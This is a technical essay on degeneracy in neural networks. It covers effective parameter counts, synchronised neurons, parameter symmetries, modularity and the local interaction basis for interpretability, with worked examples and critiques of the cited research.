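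A layer's activations are linearly dependent if there are numbers cⱼ, not all zero, such that Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ(x) = 0 on every training input. Each such dependence leaves d′ parameters free, one for each neuron in the next layer, because adding a multiple of the cⱼ to a neuron's incoming weights leaves its preactivations on the training inputs exactly the same. These changes can be any size and don't interfere with one another, so the effective parameter count falls by the full d′.

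A simple case is a neuron that never fires on the training data. Its outgoing weights can take any value because they multiply zero. A neuron with the same activation on every input also leaves a parameter free, because its activation is a multiple of the constant 1 that the biases multiply. Adjusting the corresponding bias can therefore cancel a change in one of the neuron's outgoing weights, leaving the preactivation the same.

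Exact linear dependence between activations is unlikely in a real network, so Bushnaq and colleagues use principal component analysis. They calculate the matrix G = (1/n) Σₓ h(x)h(x)ᵀ, where h(x) is the activation vector on input x and n is the number of inputs. Each eigenvalue of G is the mean squared activation along its eigenvector. If s is the root-mean-square activation along one eigenvector, changing a weight on that direction by δ typically changes a preactivation by about sδ and raises the behavioural loss in proportion to s²δ². For a loss cutoff ε, δ can therefore be as large as roughly √ε/s.

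With a cutoff of 0.0001, the weight can change by about 1 when s = 0.01, but only by about 0.01 when s = 1. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest treating directions with s below √ε as absent, which removes d′ effective parameters for each. This seems reasonable as a rough rule, but it leaves out the other factor in the derivative. Later layers could amplify a very small activation enough for its weights to matter.

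### Jacobians that lie in a subspace

The outputs can also be insensitive to some combination of preactivations. Suppose there are numbers bᵢ, not all zero, such that Σᵢ bᵢ ∂fₖ/∂pᵢ = 0 for every output and every training input. Then changing the preactivations in proportion to b has no first-order effect on the outputs. Adding a multiple of b to any column of W changes the preactivations in this way. Since W has d columns, each linear dependence in the Jacobian gives the Hessian d zero eigenvalues.

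These directions are not necessarily free, because moving along them changes the preactivations. For example, if a neuron squares its preactivation wx, the derivative of its output with respect to wx is 2wx. At w = 0 this is zero on every input, so the Hessian is zero in the w direction. But moving w away from zero changes the output by w²x², and the behavioural loss rises as w⁴. As in the earlier quartic example, w counts as half a parameter in the limit of a small cutoff.

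In a ReLU network with the later weights fixed, the output is a piecewise linear function of the preactivations. A small enough step along b therefore leaves the output exactly the same, provided that no neuron in this layer or a later one is exactly at its threshold on a training input. A larger step can push a neuron across its threshold, which changes the Jacobian and can change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues also claim that a dependence in the Jacobian between two later layers always produces one in the Jacobian from any earlier layer to the output, which seems too strong. Suppose the output is the sum of two ReLU neurons, so it doesn't respond to the difference between their activations. The Jacobian with respect to the two preactivations is (1, 0) on an input where only the first neuron fires, and (0, 1) where only the second fires. These are linearly independent, so the dependence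 at the activations doesn't carry back to the preactivations. It would if both neurons always fired on the same inputs.

### Neurons that fire on the same inputs

Two ReLU neurons in the same layer are synchronised if they fire on exactly the same training inputs. Both output their preactivations when they are on and zero when they are off. The pair therefore acts as a linear layer with an on/off switch, and the variables in a linear layer can be mixed.

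For example, suppose two synchronised neurons have output weights 5 and 1, and their preactivations on some input are 2 and 3. Together they contribute 5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 13 to the next neuron. If we add the second neuron's incoming weights to the first neuron's and change the output weights to 5 and −4, the preactivations become 5 and 3, and the contribution is still 5 × 5 − 4 × 3 = 13. On an input where the original preactivations are −1 and −2, the new ones are −3 and −2, so both neurons stay off.

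Without synchronisation, the change would alter the contribution. If the original preactivations were −1 and 3, the contribution would be 3. After the change, the preactivations would be 2 and 3, and the contribution would be 5 × 2 − 4 × 3 = −2.

Bushnaq and colleagues group the neurons of a layer into blocks with identical firing patterns. For a block of size s, an invertible s × s matrix C can multiply the incoming weights, while C⁻¹ multiplies the outgoing weights and cancels it. They require the entries of C to be non-negative, which guarantees that the neurons keep their firing pattern. Small negative entries also work on a finite data set if they don't flip the sign of any preactivation. C has s² entries, so when the neurons' preactivations are linearly independent, the block leaves s² parameters free and the whole layer leaves

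Σ_a |S_a|²,

where |S_a| is the number of neurons in block a. The diagonal entries of C are the ordinary rescaling of each ReLU neuron, which is always available. In a layer of four neurons, the possible blocks give these counts:

| Block sizes | Free dimensions | Beyond ordinary rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3, 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 |

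In the second row, the pair of synchronised neurons contributes 2² = 4 dimensions and the other two neurons contribute 1 each. The two extra dimensions come from adding some of the first neuron's incoming weights to the second's, and vice versa.

In the last row, all four neurons switch together, and the layer's incoming and outgoing weights affect the output only through their product. If the previous layer also has four neurons, there are as many free dimensions as incoming weights (16, not counting biases), so the layer adds no effective parameters compared with skipping it. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that passing variables forward linearly adds no effective parameters, so in this sense the count measures how many distinct nonlinear operations the network performs.

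Exact synchronisation is probably rare in real networks. If two neurons' activations differ meaningfully on only a few inputs, mixing them raises the behavioural loss slightly, so the freedom to mix them can still count as degeneracy at a finite cutoff.

If the preactivations in a block of size s are linearly dependent, the count for dependent activations already includes some of the block's s² free directions. To avoid counting these twice, Bushnaq and colleagues replace s with s_a, the dimension of the space that the block's preactivations span, and count only Σ_a s_a² additional free parameters.

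This correction can be too large. Suppose two synchronised neurons always have preactivations in the ratio 1 to 2, and the next layer has two neurons. The dependence between the activations leaves two parameters free, and the corrected count adds 1² = 1 for the block, for a total of three. But if the 2 × 2 matrix of outgoing weights is invertible, the incoming weights can compensate for any small change to its four entries, so four parameters are free. The block therefore adds two, which here equals its size multiplied by its dimension. Some correction is still needed, because adding the full 2² = 4 to the two from the dependence would give six.

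**Attention heads.** In a transformer, attention patterns, the weights with which a head averages over text positions, play the role of firing patterns. Suppose two heads in the same layer have identical attention patterns on the training data, for example because both always attend to the previous token. Combinations of one head's value vectors can then be added to the other's, and changing the output matrices can cancel the effect. If each head's value vectors have length 64, the pair gains 2 × 64² = 8,192 free dimensions in addition to the 4,096 that each head already has. The total is 128², the same as for a single head with value vectors of length 128. This requires no sign condition because the heads average their values linearly.

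### Turning free parameters into missing connections

Free parameters are useful for interpretability if a researcher can use them to simplify the network. Bushnaq and colleagues describe how to use the freedom from dependent activations and synchronised neurons to set connections between adjacent layers to zero. They argue that each of these free parameters, apart from ordinary rescaling, can remove at least one connection.

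The construction starts with the input layer. If its activations are linearly dependent, we can choose as many independent neurons as possible and write the others as linear combinations of them. In the earlier example, where h₃ = h₁ + 2h₂, changing a next-layer neuron's weights from (3, 1, 4) to (7, 9, 0) disconnects it from h₃ without changing its preactivation. The same change can be made for all d′ neurons in the next layer, so one dependence lets us remove d′ connections, which matches the number of free parameters.

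The next step changes the coordinates of the first hidden layer. For each synchronised block, take the square block of incoming weights that connects it to an equal number of inputs, and multiply the block's activations by the inverse of this matrix. The new weight block is then the identity matrix. For instance, two neurons might have the following weights on two inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
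|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 3 |

If a₁ and a₂ are the two activations, the new variables are (3a₁ − a₂)/5 and (2a₂ − a₁)/5. The first has weight 1 on input 1 and weight 0 on input 2, and the second has weight 0 on input 1 and weight 1 on input 2. This removes two connections, matching the two free dimensions that blocks of sizes 2, 1 and 1 have beyond ordinary rescaling. A column of weights that was already zero stays zero, so this step preserves the earlier simplification. The procedure then repeats for each later layer.

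Unlike the first step, the coordinate change requires that multiplying by the inverse before the ReLU give the same result as multiplying after it, which Bushnaq and colleagues assume. This holds if the new preactivations have the same firing pattern as the old ones, but the inverse often has negative entries, which can change the pattern. For example, if other inputs to the two neurons bring their preactivations to 1 and 4, both fire. Multiplying by the inverse after the ReLU makes the first new variable (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2, but multiplying before it makes the variable 0, because the ReLU sets −0.2 to 0.

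One could keep the original firing pattern as a separate on/off switch. The simplified connections would then correctly describe the block whenever it is on, but the switch would still depend on all of the block's inputs, so some of the complexity would just move into the switch.

The construction also requires exact dependences, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as cumbersome to extend to approximate ones. It doesn't use the parameter freedom that dependent Jacobians create. Even where it works, having fewer connections doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the remaining variables. Bushnaq and colleagues present the construction as a first example of how removing degeneracy can simplify a network, and propose the interaction basis for practical use.

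### Freedom that comes from the architecture

Synchronised neurons and dependent activations occur in a particular trained network on particular data, whereas rescaling a ReLU neuron preserves the network's output for every setting of the parameters and every input. So does permuting the neurons in a layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights. Zhao and colleagues call these transformations functional symmetries, and use the term data-dependent symmetries for transformations that preserve the output only on a given set of inputs. Which functional symmetries a network has depends on its activation function. For example, a tanh neuron can't be rescaled, but flipping the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged.

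*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that, for the ReLU networks it covers, any map of the whole parameter space that always preserves the function must be a combination of rescaling and permutation. The proof assumes that the map meets a strong smoothness condition and that each hidden layer has at least two neurons. It covers fully connected networks, convolutional networks and one type of residual network, a design in which shortcuts add a block's input to its output.

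They also measured how much redundancy the two symmetries cause. For a network with S bounded parameters, they asked how many functions are needed so that every function the network can compute is within ε of at least one of them. Ignoring symmetry, the standard upper bound grows as ε^(−S) as ε shrinks. Rescaling lowers the exponent to S − H, where H is the number of neurons that can be independently rescaled, because each rescaling removes one continuous dimension. Permutation doesn't change the exponent, but it divides the upper bound by the number of possible orderings. A layer of 128 neurons has about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ orderings, but this factor doesn't depend on ε. In terms of the learning coefficient, rescaling creates free directions, while permutation only creates separate copies of the same solution.

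The reduction from rescaling is small in wide networks. Deng and colleagues estimate the fraction H/S as about 1/(w + 1) for a deep fully connected network with w neurons in each layer, or roughly 0.2% for w = 512. Attention leaves a larger share free. In the standard design that Zhao and colleagues analyse, a head with vectors of length 64 in a model of width 768 has 196,608 weights and 8,192 free dimensions (about 4%), half from the query and key matrices and half from the value and output matrices. If a trained network's effective parameter count is far below its nominal count, most of the difference must therefore come from what the network has learned and the data it processes.

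Some freedom depends on the parameters but not on the data. For example, if a ReLU neuron's output weights are all zero, its incoming weights can change without changing the function the network computes. Deng and colleagues' theorem allows such cases because it covers only transformations that work everywhere in parameter space. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier research on these hidden symmetries of ReLU networks, which found that the number of locally free dimensions can differ even between two parameter settings that compute the same function. In those experiments, hidden symmetries were less common in networks with wider layers and more common in deeper networks.

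Data can leave parameters free even after the architectural symmetries are removed. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) studies networks in which some weights are fixed at values that differ from neuron to neuron, which can prevent an exact permutation of the neurons. It shows mathematically that if a layer's inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace, its neurons may still all be able to compute the same functions on those inputs.

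In a network that processes images, for example, a neuron with no connection to one pixel can still respond to that pixel's brightness if the neighbouring pixels carry the same information. This is linear dependence among activations again, but here it allows neurons with different connections to exchange roles.

Exchanging the roles of two neurons can require larger weights. Suppose two inputs always have values u and 0.1u, and a neuron can use only the second. It needs a weight ten times as large to get the same response as a neuron that uses the first. Bürgin and colleagues quantify this requirement as the smallest weight norm with which a neuron can compute a given function. Because training tends to favour small weights, a neuron may take on the same role in separate training runs even when other neurons could fill it. Whether two neurons are interchangeable in practice therefore depends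 on the weight norms they need as well as on which functions they can compute.

### The same function with different activations

Interpretability researchers often study activations, which some parameter changes alter considerably while leaving the network's function exactly the same. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out which such changes are possible in networks with one hidden layer.

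A network's representational geometry is the table of similarities between its hidden activation vectors, measured by the inner product for each pair of inputs. Neuroscientists use such tables to compare artificial networks with brains, on the assumption that similar geometry indicates similar computation. Each neuron contributes to every entry the product of its activations on the two inputs.

Theiss and colleagues proved that the symmetries they considered change the hidden features through combinations of three operations and their inverses:

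- **Addition** introduces a feature that has no net effect on the output, for example through a neuron with zero output weights or several neurons whose contributions cancel.
- **Duplication** copies a neuron and divides its output weights among the copies.
- **Scaling** multiplies a neuron's activation by a constant, as rescaling a ReLU neuron does.

Scaling a neuron's activation by 10 multiplies its term in the similarity table by 100. A neuron can therefore dominate the geometry while contributing little to the function, or even nothing, since zero output weights don't limit the size of its activations.

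Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, the task of deciding whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They trained networks with two ReLU neurons from random starting points and found six distinct solutions, which fell into two families that computed different functions. Solutions from different families had almost uncorrelated similarity tables. They then modified one of these networks by adding a neuron with zero output weights, duplicating it, and scaling up both copies. This moved the network's similarity table close to that of a solution from the other family without changing the network's function.

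This freedom grows with width. For a fixed function and reference table, Theiss and colleagues showed that wider ReLU networks allow a wider range of correlations with the reference, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If the test inputs are affinely independent, which is typical when their number is at most the input dimension plus one, a wide enough network can reach correlations arbitrarily close to 1 and −1 with any reference table. With 10 such inputs, 44 neurons beyond the minimum needed for the function are enough.

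These results show that a network's geometry can diverge from its function, but they do not measure how far this happens in trained networks. Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which choosing the smallest weights removes the ambiguity. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights have norm a and its outgoing weights have norm b. Its contribution to the function depends on the product ab, and for a fixed product, a² + b² is smallest when a = b. The neuron's term in the similarity table is proportional to a², which then equals ab. Each feature therefore counts in the geometry as much as it contributes to the function. Neurons that contribute nothing get zero weights, because any other weights would add to the total without changing the function.

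For ReLU networks, minimum-norm solutions have a unique geometry if they meet a feasibility condition and the features' contributions satisfy a linear independence condition. All six XOR solutions meet both conditions. But the theorem assumes that the network has the smallest possible weights for its function. Weight decay pushes the weights toward that minimum, but it competes with the training loss, and training may stop before they reach it. The proof also covers only one hidden layer, so it doesn't rule out further ambiguity in deeper networks.

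The size of an activation is weak evidence of its importance, which is a problem for researchers who look for features in activations. Sparse dictionary learning usually tries to reconstruct activations with a small squared error, so it prioritises directions with large activations whether or not later layers use them. A feature found this way may be represented in the activations without being used in the network's computation. The factorisation of the weight gradient suggests that a better test would consider the activation together with the Jacobian that measures its effect on the output. Rescaling a ReLU neuron by α multiplies its activation by α and divides the derivative of the output with respect to that activation by α, so their product does not change.

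## Why separate modules should leave more parameters free

Linear dependences and synchronised neurons create free parameters within a single layer, but Bushnaq and colleagues argued that degeneracy also depends on the network's overall organisation. They expect networks made of modules, which are parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other, to have lower learning coefficients than networks whose parts all interact. If learning favours low coefficients, it should also favour modular networks, which would be easier to interpret because a researcher could study one module at a time.

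*Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* gives an informal version of the argument. Each module does a lot internally but passes only a few variables to the others, so there should be many ways to change its interior without changing what it passes on. This argument is incomplete, because a whole network also has fixed inputs and outputs, and its interior can also be changed in many ways. Splitting the network in two adds an interface that has to stay the same, which looks like an extra constraint. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two modules that exchange variables with two that don't.

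### Two modules that share nothing

Suppose module M₁ reads input x₁, module M₂ reads input x₂, and the network outputs both results. The network's parameters fall into three groups: θ₁ inside M₁, θ₂ inside M₂, and the weights that could carry information between the modules. If the modules are completely separate, the weights in the third group are all zero. As long as they stay at zero, the behavioural loss is L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂).

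The modules' free parameters then add up. If the total loss is below ε, each module's loss is below ε, and if each module's loss is below ε/2, the total is below ε. The low-loss volume therefore lies between V₁(ε/2)V₂(ε/2) and V₁(ε)V₂(ε). If the modules' volumes shrink as ε^λ₁ and ε^λ₂, the combined volume shrinks as ε^(λ₁+λ₂). For example, if 30 of M₁'s 100 parameters are free and 20 of M₂'s 80 are free, 50 of the combined 180 are free.

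A connection can reduce this number. Suppose M₁ computes a variable v = ax₁ that only M₂ uses, M₂ outputs bv, and both weights are zero in the original network. Either weight can change alone without affecting the output, but changing both affects it. The loss is proportional to a²b², which gives the cross-shaped landscape from earlier, so the two weights count as one effective parameter. Without the connection, neither weight would affect the output, so they would count as zero effective parameters.

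### Holding the shared variables fixed

More generally, M₂ might read m variables v₁, …, v_m from inside M₁. A change to M₁'s parameters that alters one of these variables can affect M₂, so whether the change is free may depend on M₂'s parameters. Changes that leave all m variables the same can't interact with M₂ in this way. To count only these, Bushnaq and colleagues define a constrained loss for M₁:

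L₁,C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₓ (vᵢ(x, θ₁) − vᵢ⁰(x))²,

where vᵢ⁰(x) is the variable's value in the original network. The extra terms can only shrink the low-loss region, so the learning coefficient λ₁,C of the constrained loss is at least as high as λ₁. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that, with the weights between the modules held fixed, the network's effective parameter count is 2(λ₁,C + λ₂). Each additional independent variable that M₂ reads adds a constraint and so tends to raise the count.

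This formula gives only an upper bound, assuming that M₂'s output changes smoothly with the variables it reads, because M₂ may be able to compensate for a change in v. If a and b are both 1 in the example above, raising a slightly and lowering b to match leaves the output the same. The connection therefore creates a free direction, and the two weights count as one effective parameter. The formula gives two, because the constrained loss fixes a and M₂'s own loss fixes b.

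Ji and colleagues point out that for a quadratic loss, the joint coefficient estimate for a group of components is never higher than the sum of their separate estimates. For eight attention heads in the language model Pythia-1B, the joint estimate was 5.8% lower than the sum.

The modularity argument relies on interference between free directions. This interference comes only from higher-order terms in the loss, such as a²b², so neither the Hessian nor the Fisher matrix can measure it.

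### How much a weak connection counts

The constrained loss treats every variable that M₂ reads as equally important, but connections vary in strength. Suppose M₂ reads v through a single weight w. Changing v by δ changes M₂'s input by wδ and raises the behavioural loss by roughly w²δ², if we take the constant of proportionality as 1. The loss stays below ε if δ is smaller than √ε/w.

Suppose also that v could otherwise change by up to 1 in either direction. A connection of strength 1 leaves a fraction √ε of this range, and a connection of strength w leaves √ε/w. On a logarithmic scale, the first removes log(1/√ε) and the second removes log(w/√ε). The weaker connection therefore removes this share of the freedom that the full-strength one removes:

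log(w/√ε) / log(1/√ε) = 1 − 2 log w / log ε.

This holds for w between √ε and 1. If w is at or below √ε, every value in v's range satisfies the cutoff, so the connection counts as zero. Bushnaq and colleagues reach the same rule by noting that reading v through a weight w is like enforcing the constraint at a looser cutoff, ε/w². They assume that the constraints are independent and that every full-strength connection would remove about the same amount of freedom.

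For ε = 0.0001, the rule gives:

| Connection strength w | Largest allowed change in v | Share of a full-strength connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 or less | 1 (the whole range) | 0 |

When two independent connections both have strength 0.1, each leaves a tenth of its variable's range, so together they leave a hundredth of the combined range. One connection of strength 1 leaves the same fraction. In general, two independent connections of strengths w₁ and w₂ leave the same fraction as a single connection of strength w₁w₂/√ε.

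The comparison depends on the cutoff ε. At ε = 0.000001, each connection of 0.1 counts as two thirds of a full-strength one, so the two weak connections together outweigh the strong one. At ε = 0.01, the weak connections count as zero.

Reading these shares as effective parameters, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, is a problem because they define the effective parameter count as the slope of log V(ε) against log ε. For a fixed w above √ε, the allowed range of v is proportional to √ε/w, so w affects the size of the range but not the slope. By that definition, a connection of 0.1 constrains one whole parameter, just as a connection of 1 does. Bushnaq and colleagues get a fraction by writing w as ε^k and keeping k constant, which makes the connection weaker as the cutoff ε shrinks, but a trained network's weights don't depend on the cutoff.

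The rule therefore seems easier to defend as a measure of lost volume on a logarithmic scale. It still matters to the original argument, because a Bayesian learner's preference between solutions with equal loss depends on their volumes.

### Searching for the modules

The rule suggests a way to find modules in a trained network from its interaction graph, which has a node for each variable in each layer and an edge for each interaction between variables in adjacent layers. The method divides the nodes into modules so that the sum of log(w/√ε) over the edges between modules is as small as possible, counting edges with w below √ε as zero.

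With ε = 0.0001, a division that cuts one connection of strength 1 has a penalty of log 100, or about 4.6. A division that cuts three connections of strength 0.1 each has a penalty of 3 log 10, or about 6.9. The search therefore selects the first division, although a search that added up the strengths would select the second.

The criterion needs some limit on the number or size of the modules, because putting every node in one module cuts no connections and so incurs no penalty. It can also underestimate the effect of many weak connections. For example, 100 connections of 0.005 each count as zero at this cutoff. But if all 100 variables change by 1 and their effects on the output are independent, the loss rises by 100 × 0.000025 = 0.0025, which is 25 times the cutoff. When variables are correlated, the criterion overestimates their effect, because two variables that always carry the same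 information impose only one constraint. Bushnaq and colleagues expect complete independence to be rare and offer the sum of logarithms as a rough starting point.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this search. The theory counts shared variables rather than edges, so a variable that M₂ reads through ten weights should count once. The matching measure is the smallest number of nodes whose removal would disconnect two modules, but finding it required too much computation. They instead used the Leiden algorithm, a fast method for finding clusters in graphs, with logarithms of the interaction strengths as edge weights. Its score compares the total edge weight inside the modules with the amount expected by chance, so putting everything in one module doesn't raise the score.

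The researchers first tried the method on five small transformers trained on modular addition. These networks represent numbers with waves of several frequencies, and the researchers hoped to find a separate module for each frequency. In a hand-picked example, the modules mostly matched the frequencies after they adjusted the algorithm's resolution setting. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the method was unreliable. They also found no evidence of modularity in the graphs of two language models, GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M. The theory could still be right, because the graphs may have used the wrong variables or the clustering may have missed modules.

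### Does modularity reduce the full parameter count?

The calculation for separate modules holds the weights between them fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown what happens when these weights can vary, so they can't conclude that more modular networks reliably have lower effective parameter counts overall. They claim only that modularity lowers the count when all else is equal.

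This restriction matters even in the simple example. With a and b at zero, let M₂ read v through a weight w that can also change. The loss is then proportional to w²a²b². The modules are connected near w = 1 and almost separate near w = 0, but the learning coefficient is ½ in both places, so the three weights count as one effective parameter. The volume shrinks as √ε (log(1/ε))² around w = 0 and as √ε log(1/ε) around w = 1, so separation increases the volume only by a logarithmic factor.

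In other cases, the weights between modules aren't free. For example, a linear layer with two inputs and two outputs might compute each output from only its own input. The other two weights are then zero, but changing either would change an output. If the inputs are linearly independent, all four weights count as effective parameters, just as they would if none were zero.

Separating modules can also require duplicate computation. If two parts of a network need the same variable, and computing it takes 100 effective parameters, two completely separate modules need 200. A connected network can compute the variable once and share it. This reuse seems to give non-modular networks an advantage in effective parameter count, although Bushnaq and colleagues know of no compelling reason why they would have one. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) had already argued in *Basin broadness depends on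 the size and number of orthogonal features* that the breadth of a minimum depends on how many independent features a network has and how large they are. Duplicating a computation for separate outputs can increase the number of independent features.

There may also be no modular solution with a low enough loss. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, describe a common view that the best non-modular design usually outperforms the best modular one. Under the free energy formula, even a small difference in loss can outweigh a difference in learning coefficients when there is a lot of training data.

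No published experiment appears to have tested the central claim by comparing the learning coefficients of modular and non-modular networks that perform the same task equally well. There is some evidence that training produces modularity. Bushnaq and colleagues cite research in which networks trained on vision tasks had more modular weights than comparable random networks, but degeneracy isn't the only possible explanation for that result.

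Clune and colleagues simulated the evolution of networks and found that penalising connections pushed populations towards modular designs. When they selected for performance alone, many networks remained non-modular, including some that performed well. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) attributes modularity to a different penalty, applied during training and based on a model of noise. A direct test of the degeneracy argument would have to compare the learning coefficients of modular and non-modular solutions with equal loss, and let the weights between modules vary when estimating them.

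## The interaction basis and its tests

Bushnaq and colleagues used degeneracy to develop a procedure for choosing features. The procedure represents a layer in an interaction basis, which omits activation directions that never vary on the training data or never affect the output, and scales the others by how much they matter. A companion paper tested a variant on small networks and two language models.

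### Splitting the Hessian into two factors

The derivative of an output with respect to a weight is the product of an activation and a Jacobian entry. For two weights in the same layer, Wᵢⱼ and Wᵢ′ⱼ′, the matching entry of the behavioural loss's Hessian is therefore

(2/n) Σₓ hⱼ(x) hⱼ′(x) Σₖ (∂fₖ/∂pᵢ)(∂fₖ/∂pᵢ′).

A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, so its block of the Hessian has about 348 billion entries. Bushnaq and colleagues made two assumptions to simplify it. The first is that activations and Jacobians vary independently across inputs, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. The entry then becomes 2Gⱼⱼ′Kᵢᵢ′, where G is the matrix of averaged activation products and K is the matching matrix for Jacobians:

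Kᵢᵢ′ = (1/n) Σₓ Σₖ (∂fₖ/∂pᵢ)(∂fₖ/∂pᵢ′).

The second assumption is that layers are roughly independent, so the Hessian entries that link weights in different layers are zero. G and K together have about 1.2 million entries for the layer above. Their eigenvectors determine the eigenvectors of the approximate block.

This factorisation is called Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, applied it to the Fisher matrix to speed up training. Dangel and colleagues list later uses, including pruning and merging networks and estimating how individual training examples affect a model.

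The first assumption can hide free directions. Suppose an activation is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, while the Jacobian entry it multiplies is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. The two are never nonzero together, so changing the weight between them has no first-order effect and its true Hessian entry is 0. The factored version gives 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, which makes the weight look constrained. Within a layer, the factored version can't make a constrained direction look free, because a zero eigenvalue of G or K comes from a linear dependence that also makes the true Hessian zero along the corresponding directions.

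The second assumption hides free directions that involve more than one layer. For example, a network might multiply its input by w in one layer and by v in the next, with loss (wv − 1)². At w = v = 1, all four Hessian entries are 2 and the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. Setting the two entries that link the layers to zero makes both eigenvalues 2, so the free direction disappears.

Bushnaq and colleagues call these assumptions strong and cite Martens and Grosse for tests of both. The evidence is better for the first. Martens and Grosse call the factorisation a "major approximation" that is unlikely to be exact under realistic conditions, but they found that it captured the coarse structure of the Fisher matrix in a small network with four hidden layers of 20 neurons, partly trained to classify handwritten digits. On the second assumption, they found little interaction between distant layers in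 the inverse of the Fisher matrix, but the matrix itself lacks this structure. The interaction basis relies on the matrix itself, whereas an optimiser needs the inverse.

### Building the basis

The aim is to find coordinates for a layer's activations in which the activation matrix and the gradient matrix are both diagonal. K describes the next layer's preactivations, so Bushnaq and colleagues carry the Jacobians back through the weights W to get

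M = WᵀKW, with entries Mⱼⱼ′ = (1/n) Σₓ Σₖ (∂fₖ/∂hⱼ)(∂fₖ/∂hⱼ′).

M also has a zero eigenvalue for any direction that W maps to zero. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the network on the training data, subtract each activation's mean, and calculate G from the centred activations.
2. Write G as UᵀDU, where U is a rotation and D is diagonal. Rotate the activations by U, drop the coordinates whose entry in D is zero, and divide the others by the square root of their entry. This is called whitening. The new coordinates h̃ are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
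3. Calculate M in the whitened coordinates and write it as VᵀΛV. Rotating by V makes M diagonal. G is now the identity matrix, which is the same in any rotated coordinates, so this step leaves it diagonal.
4. Multiply each coordinate by the square root of its entry in Λ. Coordinates with a zero entry don't affect the output to first order, so drop them.

Combining the steps gives

ĥ = Λ^½ V (D^½)⁺ U h,

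where h is now the centred activation vector and the symbol ⁺ means that nonzero diagonal entries are inverted and zeros stay zero. These exponents come from the companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis*. The first paper prints the same exponent for both rescalings, which can't be right because step 2 divides and step 4 multiplies.

For example, suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with typical sizes 10 and 0.1, and the network's output is 0.01h₁ + 5h₂. Principal component analysis (PCA) puts h₁ first because it has 99.99% of the variance. After whitening, h̃₁ = h₁/10 and h̃₂ = 10h₂, so the output is 0.1h̃₁ + 0.5h̃₂, and the second activation accounts for 96% of its variance. M has eigenvalues 0.26 and 0, so the algorithm keeps one feature, the output itself.

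### Invariance and the linear case

If we replace the activations h with Rh, for some invertible matrix R, and the next layer's weights W with WR⁻¹, the network still computes the same function. Whitening the old and new activations gives two sets of uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, which can differ only by a rotation or reflection Q. In the new coordinates M becomes QMQᵀ, so Q transforms its eigenvectors in the same way as the coordinates, and the final features are the same up to sign. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the basis is not unique if M has repeated eigenvalues, because any rotation among the directions that share an eigenvalue gives an equally valid basis.

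Rescaling a ReLU neuron is a change of this kind, with R diagonal. It can reorder the principal components but doesn't affect the interaction basis. Mixing the neurons in a synchronised block doesn't affect the basis either, because it also multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix on the training data. However, the algorithm doesn't simplify the block itself.

In a deep linear network, the interaction basis reduces to a singular value decomposition (SVD) of each weight matrix, which writes a matrix as a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation. Let W̃ be the last weight matrix acting on whitened activations, with SVD W̃ = AΣBᵀ. The outputs then have covariance W̃W̃ᵀ = AΣ²Aᵀ, so their principal components are the entries of Aᵀf. The gradient matrix is M = W̃ᵀW̃ = BΣ²Bᵀ, which makes V = Bᵀ and Λ^½ = Σ. The layer's new features are therefore

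ĥ = ΣBᵀh̃ = AᵀW̃h̃ = Aᵀf.

In the interaction basis of a linear network, each feature in the last hidden layer equals one principal component of the output and affects no others. The same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn, so the network becomes a set of parallel chains of features. Interactions can't be sparser than this, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether the basis also disentangles nonlinear layers.

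### The local version and its graphs

The experiments used the Local Interaction Basis, or LIB. It replaces the Jacobian from a layer to the network's output with the Jacobian to the next layer's features. Computing this Jacobian requires the next layer's features, so the algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. In the final layer, it only centres the activations and rotates them to align with their principal components.

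Bushnaq and colleagues chose the local basis over the original, global one because it took less computation and gave similar results. In one network trained on modular addition, they counted the interactions needed to keep 99.9% accuracy. The global basis needed 131 across the attention layer and 82 across the fully connected layer (the MLP), while the local basis needed 133 and 82.

Once each layer has its features, the method draws them as nodes in a graph and measures the strength of every connection between adjacent layers. It uses integrated gradients, which attribute the value of a function to its inputs by averaging the gradient as the inputs grow from zero to their actual values. If Fᵢ calculates feature i from the previous layer's features, the contribution of feature j on input x is

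Aᵢⱼ(x) = ĥⱼ(x) ∫₀¹ (∂Fᵢ/∂ĥⱼ at αĥ(x)) dα.

For F = z² and z = 3, the gradient rises from 0 to 6 along the path and averages 3, so the contribution is 3 × 3 = 9, the full value of F. Multiplying z by its final gradient would give 18. The edge's weight is the root-mean-square contribution over the data set, because positive and negative contributions would cancel in a plain average.

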